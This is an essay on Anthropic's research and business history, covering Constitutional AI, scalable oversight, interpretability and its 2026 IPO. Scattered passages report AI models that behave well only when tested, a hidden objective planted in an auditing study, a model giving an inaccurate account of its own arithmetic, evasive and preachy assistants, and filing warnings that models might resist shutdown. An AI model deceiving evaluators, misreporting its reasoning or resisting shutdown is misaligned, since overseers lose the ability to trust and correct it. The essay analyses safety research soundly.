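In about 18,000 comparisons across 24 versions of the models, contractors rated the constitutional assistants as less harmful than those trained only on human feedback. The constitutional assistants were also far less evasive and usually explained why they objected to a request. Part of the improvement may come from a change in the contractors' instructions. Contractors were now told to prefer answers that were not evasive, whereas the older assistants had learned from data that probably rewarded evasiveness.

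It is also unclear how much the self-critiques contributed. Asking large models for a critique before the revision made almost no difference to their harmlessness scores. Many critiques were inaccurate or exaggerated, yet the revised answers were generally better. The researchers kept the step because it might make the model's reasoning more transparent, but an inaccurate critique is a poor explanation of why the model changed its answer.

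With too much training, the assistants became preachy, telling people who had asked hostile questions that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues reduced this partly by rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction. Rewriting them was much easier than collecting tens of thousands of new human judgements, a practical advantage that doesn't depend on one's views about superhuman AI.

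### What had become of these methods by 2026?

RLHF became a standard part of training chatbots, but by 2026 it was only one of several kinds of reinforcement learning used. Training on mathematics and programming avoids the problem of raters who miss mistakes, but it doesn't help with questions of judgement or values, which were the reason for using human feedback.

Anthropic still trains Claude with a constitution, but a very different one. The 2022 principles were short instructions that the researchers chose fairly casually. The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 is a long document that explains the reasons for the values it wants Claude to have. AI feedback has also spread well beyond Anthropic.

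Progress on scalable oversight has been less certain. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) lists two later methods that researchers assessed with sandwiching: training a larger model on a small model's imperfect labels, and having language models write the tests. The original MMLU experiment would no longer work, because the best models now score about as well as the experts were expected to. Repeating it would require a harder task on which experts still outperform the models.

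*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) identifies a problem that sandwiching only postpones. If a system trained this way appears to misbehave on a task that people cannot judge, its supervisor has to decide whether the system is wrong or has seen something the supervisor missed. An expert can settle this in a sandwiching experiment, but nobody can when the system is more capable than any expert.

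### Was RLHF safety research?

People worried about AI safety have argued about RLHF since ChatGPT made its commercial value obvious. Two months after ChatGPT's release, Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the method, defended it in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He argued that the simplest plausible approach to alignment is for people to judge a system's actions by their likely consequences and train it to take actions they rate highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. In his view, much earlier alignment work dealt with problems that RLHF already solves, rather than with these failures.

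Christiano thought work on RLHF had done little to speed up AI, because companies could get nearly the same results by training models to imitate good examples, and someone would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He did not claim that all work on RLHF was good for safety.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The critic guessed that ChatGPT had done as much to advance AI as $10 billion of extra investment, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its release.

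The commenters looked for evidence in two earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had trained the first to imitate the outputs that reviewers rated highest, and the second with reinforcement learning. One commenter called the improvement real but modest, though others pointed out that the models might have learned from different text. Some thought ChatGPT had succeeded because it was free and easy to use. The critic later cited Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot as an example of what companies could manage without RLHF, but this relied on Gwern's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

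They also disagreed about how much $10 billion mattered. The critic put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. One person who replied estimated that this might bring general AI forward by a week or two, and that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed it by one to four weeks. The critic thought this money was several times more harmful than most AI investment because more of it went towards general AI. These were all guesses, and people who agreed that RLHF had helped companies still disagreed about whether it had mattered much.

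Christiano's claim that others would have developed RLHF anyway also weakens the case for its safety benefits, because it implies that safety researchers only made those benefits arrive sooner. According to another reply in the discussion, doing something sooner, and in a different way, matters a lot. That is a fair point, but it applies equally to RLHF's commercial effects.

In March 2023, Anthropic said it believed RLHF was safety research, because it could not have developed Constitutional AI or done its work on debate without RLHF. It added that if alignment methods also made models more valuable, companies would have a reason to invest in safety.

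The first argument is sound, since Constitutional AI begins with a model trained by RLHF and reuses most of the same procedure. Anyone who makes the second argument concedes much of what the critics say. Anthropic can't have been surprised by the commercial value, because seven months before ChatGPT, Bai and colleagues wrote that aligned models would probably be easier to use and deploy than raw ones. They also published their helpfulness data for other researchers, which helped anyone building an assistant, whatever their reasons.

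RLHF was both safety research and product development. Its value for safety depends largely on whether researchers used it to reach the harder problems that Christiano described. Anthropic began working on those problems in 2022, with its papers on oversight and AI feedback.

### What might a group with long timelines have chosen?

The introductions to the four papers give no date for human-level AI, and much of the work makes sense without one. Askell and colleagues wanted to reduce the harm from toxic or biased text that existing models produced, which would be worthwhile even if human-level AI were a century away. A company that only wanted a good chatbot would also have used human feedback. OpenAI and Google both published similar work in early 2022, so Anthropic's choice of project is weak evidence of when it expected human-level AI.

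Constitutional AI also saved money, made the training goals easier to read and let researchers change them quickly. But these benefits don't easily explain why Bai and colleagues removed all human labels for harm. A group that expected people to remain better judges than models for decades could have kept some labels and used AI feedback to extend them. Bai and colleagues called their method an extreme form of scaled supervision, and they wanted to find out whether it was viable before they needed it.

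The oversight experiment is the best evidence that Anthropic expected more powerful models soon and was preparing for them. Bowman and colleagues admitted that such methods were often unnecessary and cumbersome with the models of 2022, when experts could still check the answers. A group with long timelines might have waited to test the methods on better models. But Amodei and others had written about scalable oversight in 2016, four years before the scaling laws. Belief in scaling did not create his interest in the problem, though it may have made the problem more urgent for him.

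A belief in long timelines would probably have changed how Anthropic worked more than which problems it chose. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Amodei said that universities were good at inventing new methods and that some safety research needed little or no access to large models. If Anthropic had expected to have decades, it could have concentrated on that work and put more effort into theory, in case a different design replaced the transformer. It could also have let other companies pay to train 52-billion-parameter models, and studied such models once they became cheap.

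## Why did Anthropic invest early in interpretability?

Human and AI feedback are both based on a model's answers, so they could miss a model that behaves well only during tests. In March 2023 Anthropic described mechanistic interpretability, another way to check models, as "a big, risky bet." Researchers would work out what a network computes, much as a programmer might reconstruct an unknown program's source code, and then review those computations for anything unsafe.

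Anthropic expected to need this check most if its other methods seemed to work. Good supervision might produce a model that passed even honeypot tests, in which researchers tempt a model to misbehave. Such a model could be safe, or it could be behaving well only to pass the tests. Anthropic thought telling these cases apart would be "merely very difficult" with interpretability, but nearly impossible without it.

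### A bet on transformers

The belief in scaling made interpretability research look more useful. If powerful systems will be larger versions of today's transformers, anyone who studies how transformers work is already studying those future systems. And if those systems may arrive within about a decade, as the founders thought possible, research that needs years to mature has to start immediately.

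A group that expected a new architecture might have preferred questions that apply to any architecture, such as the Alignment Research Center's question of how to get honest reports from an AI system.

Interpretability results depend on a model's design. Chris Olah and others had worked on vision networks before Anthropic existed, but *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) reported that transformers required a rather different approach. Even small differences can matter. GPT-2 handles token positions differently from Anthropic's models, and Anthropic's researchers saw signs that GPT-2 used another mechanism for the same job. If another design had replaced the transformer in 2023, much of the early work would have lost its value.

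Belief in scaling gave Olah and his colleagues a reason to move to language models, but his earlier research also shows that it did not create his interest in interpretability. Commercial value was apparently not a motive either, since Dario Amodei told Patel in 2023 that when the founders started Anthropic, none of them had thought interpretability might make models more capable.

On the Future of Life Institute podcast in 2022, Amodei said he hoped a few patterns would recur everywhere in a model, as neurons do in the brain. He did not expect a giant atlas explaining each of the model's hundred billion parameters. Few other groups were trying to reverse engineer language models in this way, so Anthropic released its software tools and about 15 hours of video lectures to help others start.

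### Starting with two layers

A transformer has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers consist of heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers consist of neurons and process the information at each token separately. GPT-3 has 96 layers and alternates between the two kinds. Elhage and colleagues studied models with at most two attention layers and no MLP layers. They called the omission "a major weakness" and explained that they had been much less successful with MLP layers.

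With no layers, a model can use only the current token, so it can at best learn common pairs, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". A single attention layer lets it also use one earlier token. If "keep" appeared earlier, an attention head can raise the probability of "mind" after "in", or of "bay" after "at".

This causes errors because one part of the head determines which earlier token to use, and another determines what to predict from it, regardless of the current word. A head that favours both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must also favour "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues found errors like this by examining the model's parameters, an early example of using interpretability to explain a model's mistakes.

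Their understanding had limits even at this size. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one table describing what a head does has 2.5 billion entries. They compared it to a large database, where a person can understand how a query works without being able to remember all the contents.

With two layers, the models developed induction heads, which continue a pattern that has appeared earlier in the text. Take the sequence "The cat sat on the mat. The cat":

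1. In the first layer, a head adds information to each token about the one before it. The token "sat" now carries a record that it came after "cat".
2. At the second "cat", the induction head in the second layer searches for an earlier token that came after "cat", and finds "sat".
3. It raises the probability that "sat" comes next.

The same procedure works on random tokens that have never appeared together, so the model cannot have memorised the answer. An ordinary one-layer model cannot do this, because the search needs information from an earlier layer.

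### A sudden change during training

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examined whether this simple mechanism might explain most in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better by using what is already in its prompt. The study analysed 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters and measured in-context learning as the drop in loss from the 50th token of a passage to the 500th.

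Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15. It then rose quickly to about 0.4, meaning the model typically gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position as at the earlier one. The jump came after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or somewhat earlier in the smallest models. Induction heads formed during the same period.

Olsson and colleagues used the opening of *Harry Potter* to examine what had changed. The models became much better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared several times in the passage. They became worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Mrs" had previously come before "Dursley". One would expect both the successes and the mistakes from induction heads.

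The change was also visible as a small bump in the loss curve. Most individual abilities, including arithmetic, contribute too little to the total loss to show up there. People who studied scaling could now see an abrupt change in the overall loss and trace it to particular parts of the network.

Timing alone does not show that induction heads caused the improvement, so Olsson and colleagues tested this in two ways. They altered the attention layer so that even a one-layer model could form induction heads. That model went through the change, and an altered two-layer model went through it earlier than usual. They also removed heads one at a time from trained small models. In the models without MLP layers, almost all the in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads.

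The evidence for large models was weaker. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their full-scale models. They had only about 15 snapshots of each large model's training, compared with 200 for a small one, so they could not date the changes precisely. Another mechanism that needs several layers might also have formed at the same time and caused much of the effect. The researchers acknowledged these limits and described their case for large models as correlational.

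"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes induction heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that did more than copy. One matched words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another worked on lists of labelled word pairs, where, for example, a month followed by an animal was labelled 0 and a colour followed by a fruit was labelled 3. It gave about 65 percent of its attention to earlier examples in the correct category. These findings make a broader role for induction heads plausible, but a few hand-picked examples cannot show how much of a large model's learning depends on such heads.

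Later research has strengthened the causal case somewhat. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance on an artificial prediction task once all their induction heads were removed. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before but still better than chance, so something else was also contributing to its performance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

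In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) used a mathematical analysis of a simplified transformer to find how long an induction head takes to appear. The time grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context would make it take about four times as long. Safety researchers would like to make this kind of prediction for dangerous abilities, but so far it covers a very simple ability.

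### Why one neuron stands for several things

MLP layers were harder to interpret because their neurons seldom have one clear meaning. The same neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so researchers cannot work out what the model is doing just by labeling each neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explained how this could happen. A network can represent more features, meaning properties of the input, than it has dimensions, which the paper calls superposition.

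In their simplest example, a network had to compress five features, some more important than others, into two numbers and then reconstruct them. The researchers varied how often each feature was absent. The table's last column is a calculation that assumes the features occur independently.

| How often each feature is absent | What the network stored | Chance that two or more are present |
|---|---|---|
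| Never | The two most important features, each with its own dimension | 100% |
| 80% of the time | Four features, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions | 26% |
| 90% of the time | All five, arranged as a pentagon | 8% |

The pentagon works because the features rarely occur together. Each feature is an arrow from the centre to a corner. If only one is present, its two neighbours also seem to be present, at about 31 percent of its strength, because their arrows point partly in the same direction. The other two get negative readings. The network can remove the false signals by subtracting a small amount from every reading and treating negative results as zero. When two features occur together, their signals mix and the network may make mistakes.

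Now suppose that each of the two numbers is the activation of one neuron. If one corner of the pentagon lies along the first neuron's axis, that neuron responds positively to three of the five features, so it has no single clear meaning even though the features are distinct. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a layer with a few thousand neurons in a real network could represent vastly more features than it has neurons, if those features are rare.

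Elhage and colleagues warned that it was "very unclear" what would carry over from their toy networks to real ones. Researchers are still working out the theory. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studied the case where all features are equally important and still found a stage in which a network stored more features than it had dimensions but left others out.

Superposition might help explain scaling laws. Amodei told Patel that nobody really knew why scaling worked. He guessed that models first learn common patterns, such as the order of nouns and verbs, and that each increase in size lets them learn rarer ones. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) tries to connect superposition to scaling. Its toy networks tended to represent frequent features better, and they represented most features either almost fully or hardly at all. That fits Amodei's guess, though language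 is much messier than the artificial data.

### From one layer to Claude

If features are mixed together across neurons, researchers need a way to separate them. Anthropic used dictionary learning, which looks for a large set of directions, only a few of which are needed at a time to reconstruct the neurons' activity. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct this activity while keeping most of its units at zero.

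In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They separated its activity into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Human raters found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons.

A year after the toy models paper, Anthropic had a promising method, but had shown it to work only on a model far too small for practical use. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was selling at the time. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues extracted up to 34 million features from a middle layer, and used scaling laws to decide how to train the autoencoders. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in images and in text in several languages. When the researchers increased its activation far beyond the normal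 range, the model claimed to be the bridge. Interventions like this show that a feature affects the model's behaviour.

The same work showed that the method was far from complete. About 65 percent of the features in the largest dictionary never became active. Anthropic estimated that finding all the features of Claude 3 Sonnet with this technique would take far more compute than training the model had. A safety review that covers only some of the features could miss one that is important for safety.

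Knowing which features are present also does not explain how the model uses them. In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers published a method called circuit tracing, which tracks how some features influence others. They applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered Austin. Replacing them with features for California changed the answer to Sacramento.

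Another example has clearer implications for safety. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the size of the answer and another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as children are taught to do. This explanation was plausible but did not match the calculation the researchers had traced. People supervising a model therefore cannot rely on it to explain itself accurately, even when it has no reason to mislead them.

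Circuit tracing gave the researchers satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Understanding the result for a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours, and even then the method captured only part of the computation. By 2025 models were writing long chains of reasoning and working on tasks for hours, so the gap between what a model could do and what anyone could explain was probably growing.

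### A race with a date

Amodei wrote about this gap in an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He described a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027. He also thought a "country of geniuses" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and was very concerned about deploying such systems without understanding them better.

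Amodei's longer-term aim was something like an MRI scan that could reveal a wide range of faults, including a tendency to lie or seek power. He would have bet strongly on reaching that point in five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. By his estimates, powerful AI could arrive several years before the scan. The 2027 goal therefore looks more like an attempt to catch up than a forecast that interpretability would be ready in time. He wanted other companies to assign more people to the problem, and argued that export controls on chips could give democracies time to work on it.

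He cited an experiment in which one Anthropic team deliberately gave a model a hidden fault and other teams tried to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) reports that three of the four teams succeeded, while the fourth, which could use the model only through an API, failed. This supports the founders' view that safety researchers need more access to a model than customers get. The result is weaker evidence for interpretability, because the successful teams could also search the training data. A fault that colleagues planted may also be easier to find than one that nobody intended.

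### The critics' case

Patel had raised a more basic objection in 2023. He said that microeconomists who separately studied restaurants, tourism and baking still might not know whether a recession was coming. He asked why an account of induction heads should ever lead to an answer about whether a model wants to kill people.

Amodei replied that he did not need to understand every detail. He hoped to see broad features, such as plans that differed greatly from the model's stated actions. He noted that brain scans can predict better than chance whether a person is a psychopath. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because a scan that is merely better than chance would be useless for approving a dangerous system. Amodei said he did not know whether the approach would work, but he thought researchers had to understand the small parts before they could recognise the large patterns.

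He also saw a danger in training a model to look safe on the scan, because developers may teach it to hide the problem and lose their independent test. Repeatedly adjusting the training by hand after looking at the results would also weaken the test, though more slowly.

The best-known doubts about the tools came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team in March 2025. The team tested whether sparse autoencoders could help recognise harmful requests, and compared them with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a model's internal activity. The probes worked very well, even on requests unlike those in their training data. Classifiers that used the autoencoders' features did worse on the unfamiliar requests. The team decided to give sparse autoencoder research lower priority.

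This is a serious result because it tested sparse autoencoders on a task that people need done, and a probe, which takes much less compute, did better. A probe requires labelled examples, however, so it can find only what someone already knows to look for, while a sparse autoencoder might reveal a problem that nobody had thought of. Google DeepMind's researchers accepted that autoencoders could still be useful for this kind of exploration. But their ability to find unknown problems, which is the most important claim made for them, remains untested because it is much harder to measure than the ability to recognise harmful requests.

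Neel Nanda, who had co-written Anthropic's first two papers on transformers and now led the Google DeepMind team, went further that May, arguing that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI, because researchers could never be sure they had missed nothing. He thought it could still be one safeguard among several. In 2022 Amodei had also wanted several methods that failed in different ways. The two men disagree mainly about how reliable interpretability could become, and the results so far support Nanda's view.

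### Did this research need large models?

Interpretability doesn't fit well with the claim that safety research needs frontier models. Anthropic's researchers discovered induction heads in a two-layer network and explained superposition with networks that a student could train. The small models that Olsson and colleagues trained for their study each used less than a ten-thousandth of GPT-3's compute. The largest of their full-scale models had 13 billion parameters, although Anthropic already had one with 52 billion.

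Amodei accepted some of this. In 2023 he told Patel that interpretability might be the one area of safety research where people had made a lot of progress without frontier models. He added that powerful models were becoming useful for interpreting weaker ones. OpenAI had recently used one of its best models to explain the neurons in GPT-2, and Anthropic had found the approach helpful too.

Large models mattered more for testing whether the discoveries were useful. Researchers could not learn from a one-layer network whether dictionary learning would work on Claude 3 Sonnet, and only Anthropic, which had trained the model, could test it.

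Someone who cared only about interpretability could have spent those first years at a university, or at a small institute that trained its own tiny transformers. Working at Anthropic gave Olah's team colleagues, computing power and, later, a series of commercial models to study. But the team's founding discoveries did not depend on training the largest models, which makes them the clearest exception to the founders' argument for starting a company that would train such models.

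## Did the need for large models draw Anthropic into the race it feared?

Olah's team could have begun its work almost anywhere, but Anthropic also wanted to train large models, which cost far more than a small research institute could afford. In March 2023 Anthropic called this a "difficult trade-off" because it did not want safety research to speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but also did not want the most careful researchers to have to work with models far behind the frontier.

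### From research money to a product

The first money came largely from people who already cared about AI safety. In May 2021 Anthropic announced that it had raised $124 million for "computationally-intensive research" and prototypes (Anthropic, 2021). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to AI safety work, led the round. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, another such donor, also invested, as did Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Dario Amodei said the company would concentrate on research "in the immediate term" but that its goal was to build more capable systems and then deploy them, so Anthropic never claimed to be purely a research institute.

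By Gwern's estimate of GPT-3's cost, $124 million would have paid for about 25 training runs of that size, with nothing left for salaries or failed experiments. It would have paid for only a quarter of a run with a hundred times as much compute. Anyone who expected the largest models to keep growing could see that Anthropic would soon need more money.

In April 2022 Anthropic announced that it had raised another $580 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round, and his colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also invested. Anthropic, which then had about 40 staff, planned to build "large-scale experimental infrastructure" for studying the safety of models that need a lot of compute.

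FTX paid $500 million for its stake, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. That was about 70 percent of the total Anthropic had announced for its first two rounds. Blockworks dates the purchase to 2021, so FTX may have committed the money months before the announcement. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Anthropic kept the money, and FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the shares for about $1.3 billion, as crypto.news' *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m* reports. But Anthropic had lost its richest backer from the effective altruism movement, and its next round would have to appeal more to ordinary investors.

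Anthropic trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and could have sold it, but decided to use it for safety research instead. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4. It explained that Claude's lead over the best publicly available models had narrowed by then.

Outsiders cannot check how good that first Claude was, but the explanation is plausible. Anthropic's papers from 2022 describe conversations with a capable 52-billion-parameter assistant. By waiting, Anthropic lost the chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot. The loss may have seemed smaller at the time, since nobody knew how popular chatbots would be, and a company of 40 people would have struggled to serve millions of users.

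Within a month of the release, the news site TechCrunch obtained a document that Anthropic had written for investors. According to a summary of TechCrunch's report in AIwire (2023), Anthropic was seeking $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion and told investors that its models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy". It also predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up".

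The document described a future model called Claude-Next, which would be ten times as capable as the best existing AI and cost a billion dollars over 18 months. Training it would take on the order of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about 30 times the compute used for GPT-3. A month earlier, Anthropic had guessed that the best models of 2023 used about 50 times as much compute as GPT-3. By Anthropic's own figures, Claude-Next would have needed roughly as much compute as its competitors' best existing models, so the plan was less aggressive than it sounded. It still shows what Anthropic thought investors wanted to hear.

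Anthropic raised $450 million that May. In its announcement, it promised improvements to its "API and chat products", and the text reads quite differently from the announcements of its first two rounds. Yasmin Razavi, who specialised in fast-growing software companies at the venture capital firm Spark Capital, joined the board.

The prediction that nobody would catch up has not come true. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites an Epoch AI estimate that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, and adds that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has held the lead for long. The founders left OpenAI believing that they were "on a clock", and in 2023 they told investors something similar. So far, companies have had more time to compete than the founders suggested.

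### Had Anthropic promised to stay behind?

Some early supporters say Anthropic's leaders told them the company would not push the frontier and would release only models no better than its competitors' best. The leaders apparently said this in private, so most of the evidence is what people remember hearing.

The public record contains no such promise. The closest Anthropic came was in March 2023, when it wrote that it generally did not publish its work on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress." It also said it would be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier abilities. Neither limiting publication nor being thoughtful about demonstrations rules out releasing the best model in the world. But Anthropic had just explained that it waited to release Claude until the gap had narrowed, and a reader could easily have taken this as a general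 policy.

The leaked pitch strengthened the suspicion that Anthropic told different people different things. In it, Anthropic promised investors a model ten times as capable as any in existence. The pitch would still be consistent with a policy of not leading if Anthropic meant to leave newcomers behind while only keeping pace with OpenAI, but that is a strained reading.

Whatever Anthropic had said in private, by March 2024 it was no longer staying behind its competitors. That month it released Claude 3 Opus and said the model outperformed the best ones from OpenAI and Google. In October 2024 it became the first large laboratory to offer a model that could operate a computer by itself, though the early version worked poorly. It never announced a change of policy. Anthropic probably let people believe it would be more restrained than it was, though nobody can show that it broke a formal promise.

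By May 2026 Anthropic's rise had left OpenAI "playing catch-up", in the words of The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic still held some models back. Fortune (2026) reported that it had given only selected users access to its Mythos model, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software before hackers could exploit them. In 2022 it had held back a model for fear of starting the kind of race it was in by 2026.

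### What Anthropic told investors in 2026

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus for a public share sale. It published the prospectus that October. According to figures quoted by thezvi, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. In five years, it had used less than $10 billion of its investors' money. It had been raising money mainly to pay for compute it had not yet received.

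The prospectus lists huge contracts with suppliers, several of which also compete with Anthropic. The figures in the table come from thezvi and the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

| Supplier | Agreed spending | Other ties to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Develops the competing Grok models |
| Google | $111 billion | Shareholder; develops the competing Gemini models |
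| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Shareholder |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion | Rent out chips made by Nvidia, a shareholder |
| Microsoft | $31 billion | Shareholder; also a major investor in OpenAI |

These contracts add up to roughly $460 billion. Estimates of the total vary because some of Anthropic's agreements can be cancelled and others were still being planned. The largest figure is about $895.4 billion for all purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and related infrastructure. It comes from an amended filing of 2 November, summarised in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would take about 13 years to bring in that much. In an earlier interview with Fortune, Amodei mocked unnamed competitors for buying so many data centres that they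 might "over-leverage" themselves.

Anthropic's shares, offered at $83, began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and closed 17 percent higher at $97.17, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports. The share sale raised $81.3 billion, the most of any stock market debut, and companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought another $26 billion of shares privately. At the offer price, the seven founders' combined stake of about 10 percent was worth nearly $150 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

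Anthropic told these investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company also warned that models might resist being shut down, and that AI systems that help build their successors could pass on flaws that are hard to detect. New models might arrive faster than Anthropic could test and protect them. Wang and Soni's (2026) *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* describes a draft in which the company admitted that models may notice when they are being tested, which makes the tests less informative.

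Warnings like these are weak evidence of how worried a company is. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia Law School, points out in Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* that disclosing a risk protects a company from claims of securities fraud if disaster strikes. Thezvi thinks the prospectus plays down the danger by mentioning extinction only briefly and treating controlling AI mostly as an ordinary engineering problem.

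Anthropic told investors that new models drive its revenue, and that a company has to keep releasing them in an overlapping series to stay at the frontier, according to Wang and Soni. More than 80 percent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Safak. Anthropic also warned that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with competitors that don't take them. It had said in September that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work.

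That last figure implies that roughly 94 percent of the research compute that week went to something other than safety. It covers only one week, and safety experiments may need less compute than training does, but it is still awkward for a company whose founders wanted large models mainly to study safety.

None of this forces Anthropic to keep racing, at least for a year or so. Of its $895.4 billion in commitments, $69.8 billion was due within 12 months, and on 30 September it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. The November share sales added about $105 billion, not counting the shares the founders sold for themselves. Anthropic would also keep earning money from its existing models during a pause in training. It could survive a long pause, but it might lose its position. Two customers provided almost a quarter of its revenue in 2025, and many of its largest customers have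 no long-term contract, as Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* notes.

Ordinary shareholders could not stop the founders from pausing either. The founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, elects four of the seven directors. If Anthropic keeps racing, it is because the people who run it think stopping would be worse.

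### The charge of acceleration

Some critics in the AI safety community think the founders were speeding up AI long before they had shareholders. These critics accept that the founders worried about safety, but argue that the founders' actions repeatedly brought dangerous systems closer.

The charge starts with the founders' work at OpenAI on GPT-2 and then GPT-3. Amodei wanted to make GPT-3 as large as possible, and it had ten times as many parameters as any earlier model of its type. Members of the group also published the scaling laws and a detailed description of GPT-3, although anyone who wanted more time for safety research had good reason to keep both secret.

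Hao reports that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, responded to GPT-3 by urging his division to pool its compute and train one giant model. DeepMind already employed Geoffrey Irving, a former member of OpenAI's safety team, who had brought a memo arguing for scaling up language models. Because of GPT-3, DeepMind put more resources into the idea. Researchers at Meta asked for similar resources and, when their leaders refused, gathered what compute they could find. The Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu also began to work on large models, though only as one project among many.

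Hao rejects the excuse that someone else would soon have done the same. Google's leaders did not act on Dean's suggestion until ChatGPT alarmed them. A Chinese researcher told her that no team in China could have got a billion dollars for the technology without explaining exactly what it would be good for. She concludes that even in Silicon Valley, other companies and investors did not invest heavily in scaling until after ChatGPT. In her view, scaling that early required OpenAI's unusual combination of billionaire backers, ideology and Altman's talent for raising money.

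Then the group founded Anthropic, which gave investors another company to back and chip makers another large customer. It may also have weakened opposition to advanced AI, because engineers who feared the technology and might have campaigned against it could now join a laboratory that built it in the name of safety. Critics contrast the founders with Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who had co-written a paper on whether language models had become too big. She lost her job at Google in December 2020, the same month the founders left OpenAI, though Google said she had resigned.

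The critics make a similar complaint about human feedback, which made chatbots more useful as well as better behaved.

### Would it have happened anyway?

By the time Anthropic trained Claude, several other laboratories had models at least as large as GPT-3. DeepMind described Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, in December 2021, and Google described a 540-billion-parameter version of PaLM in April 2022. This is a good defence of Anthropic's decision to train Claude, because doing so added little to what already existed. It also shows that Google was willing to pay for enormous models before ChatGPT, so Hao's claim is true of unlimited spending but not of scaling in general.

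It is a much weaker defence of GPT-3, however, because Gopher and PaLM came after GPT-3, and laboratories may have built them because of it. The models that existed just before GPT-3 are a better comparison. Google released T5, with 11 billion parameters, in October 2019, and Microsoft announced a model with 17 billion in February 2020. The largest language models had grown about tenfold in the year since GPT-2. At that rate, someone would have reached GPT-3's size around February 2021, nine months after OpenAI did.

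This calculation is crude and probably an underestimate, because GPT-2 had itself encouraged others to build larger models. Some critics guess that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. I don't know of any evidence that could settle whether the true figure is closer to nine months or several years, since it depends on what Google's executives would have done if nobody had embarrassed them.

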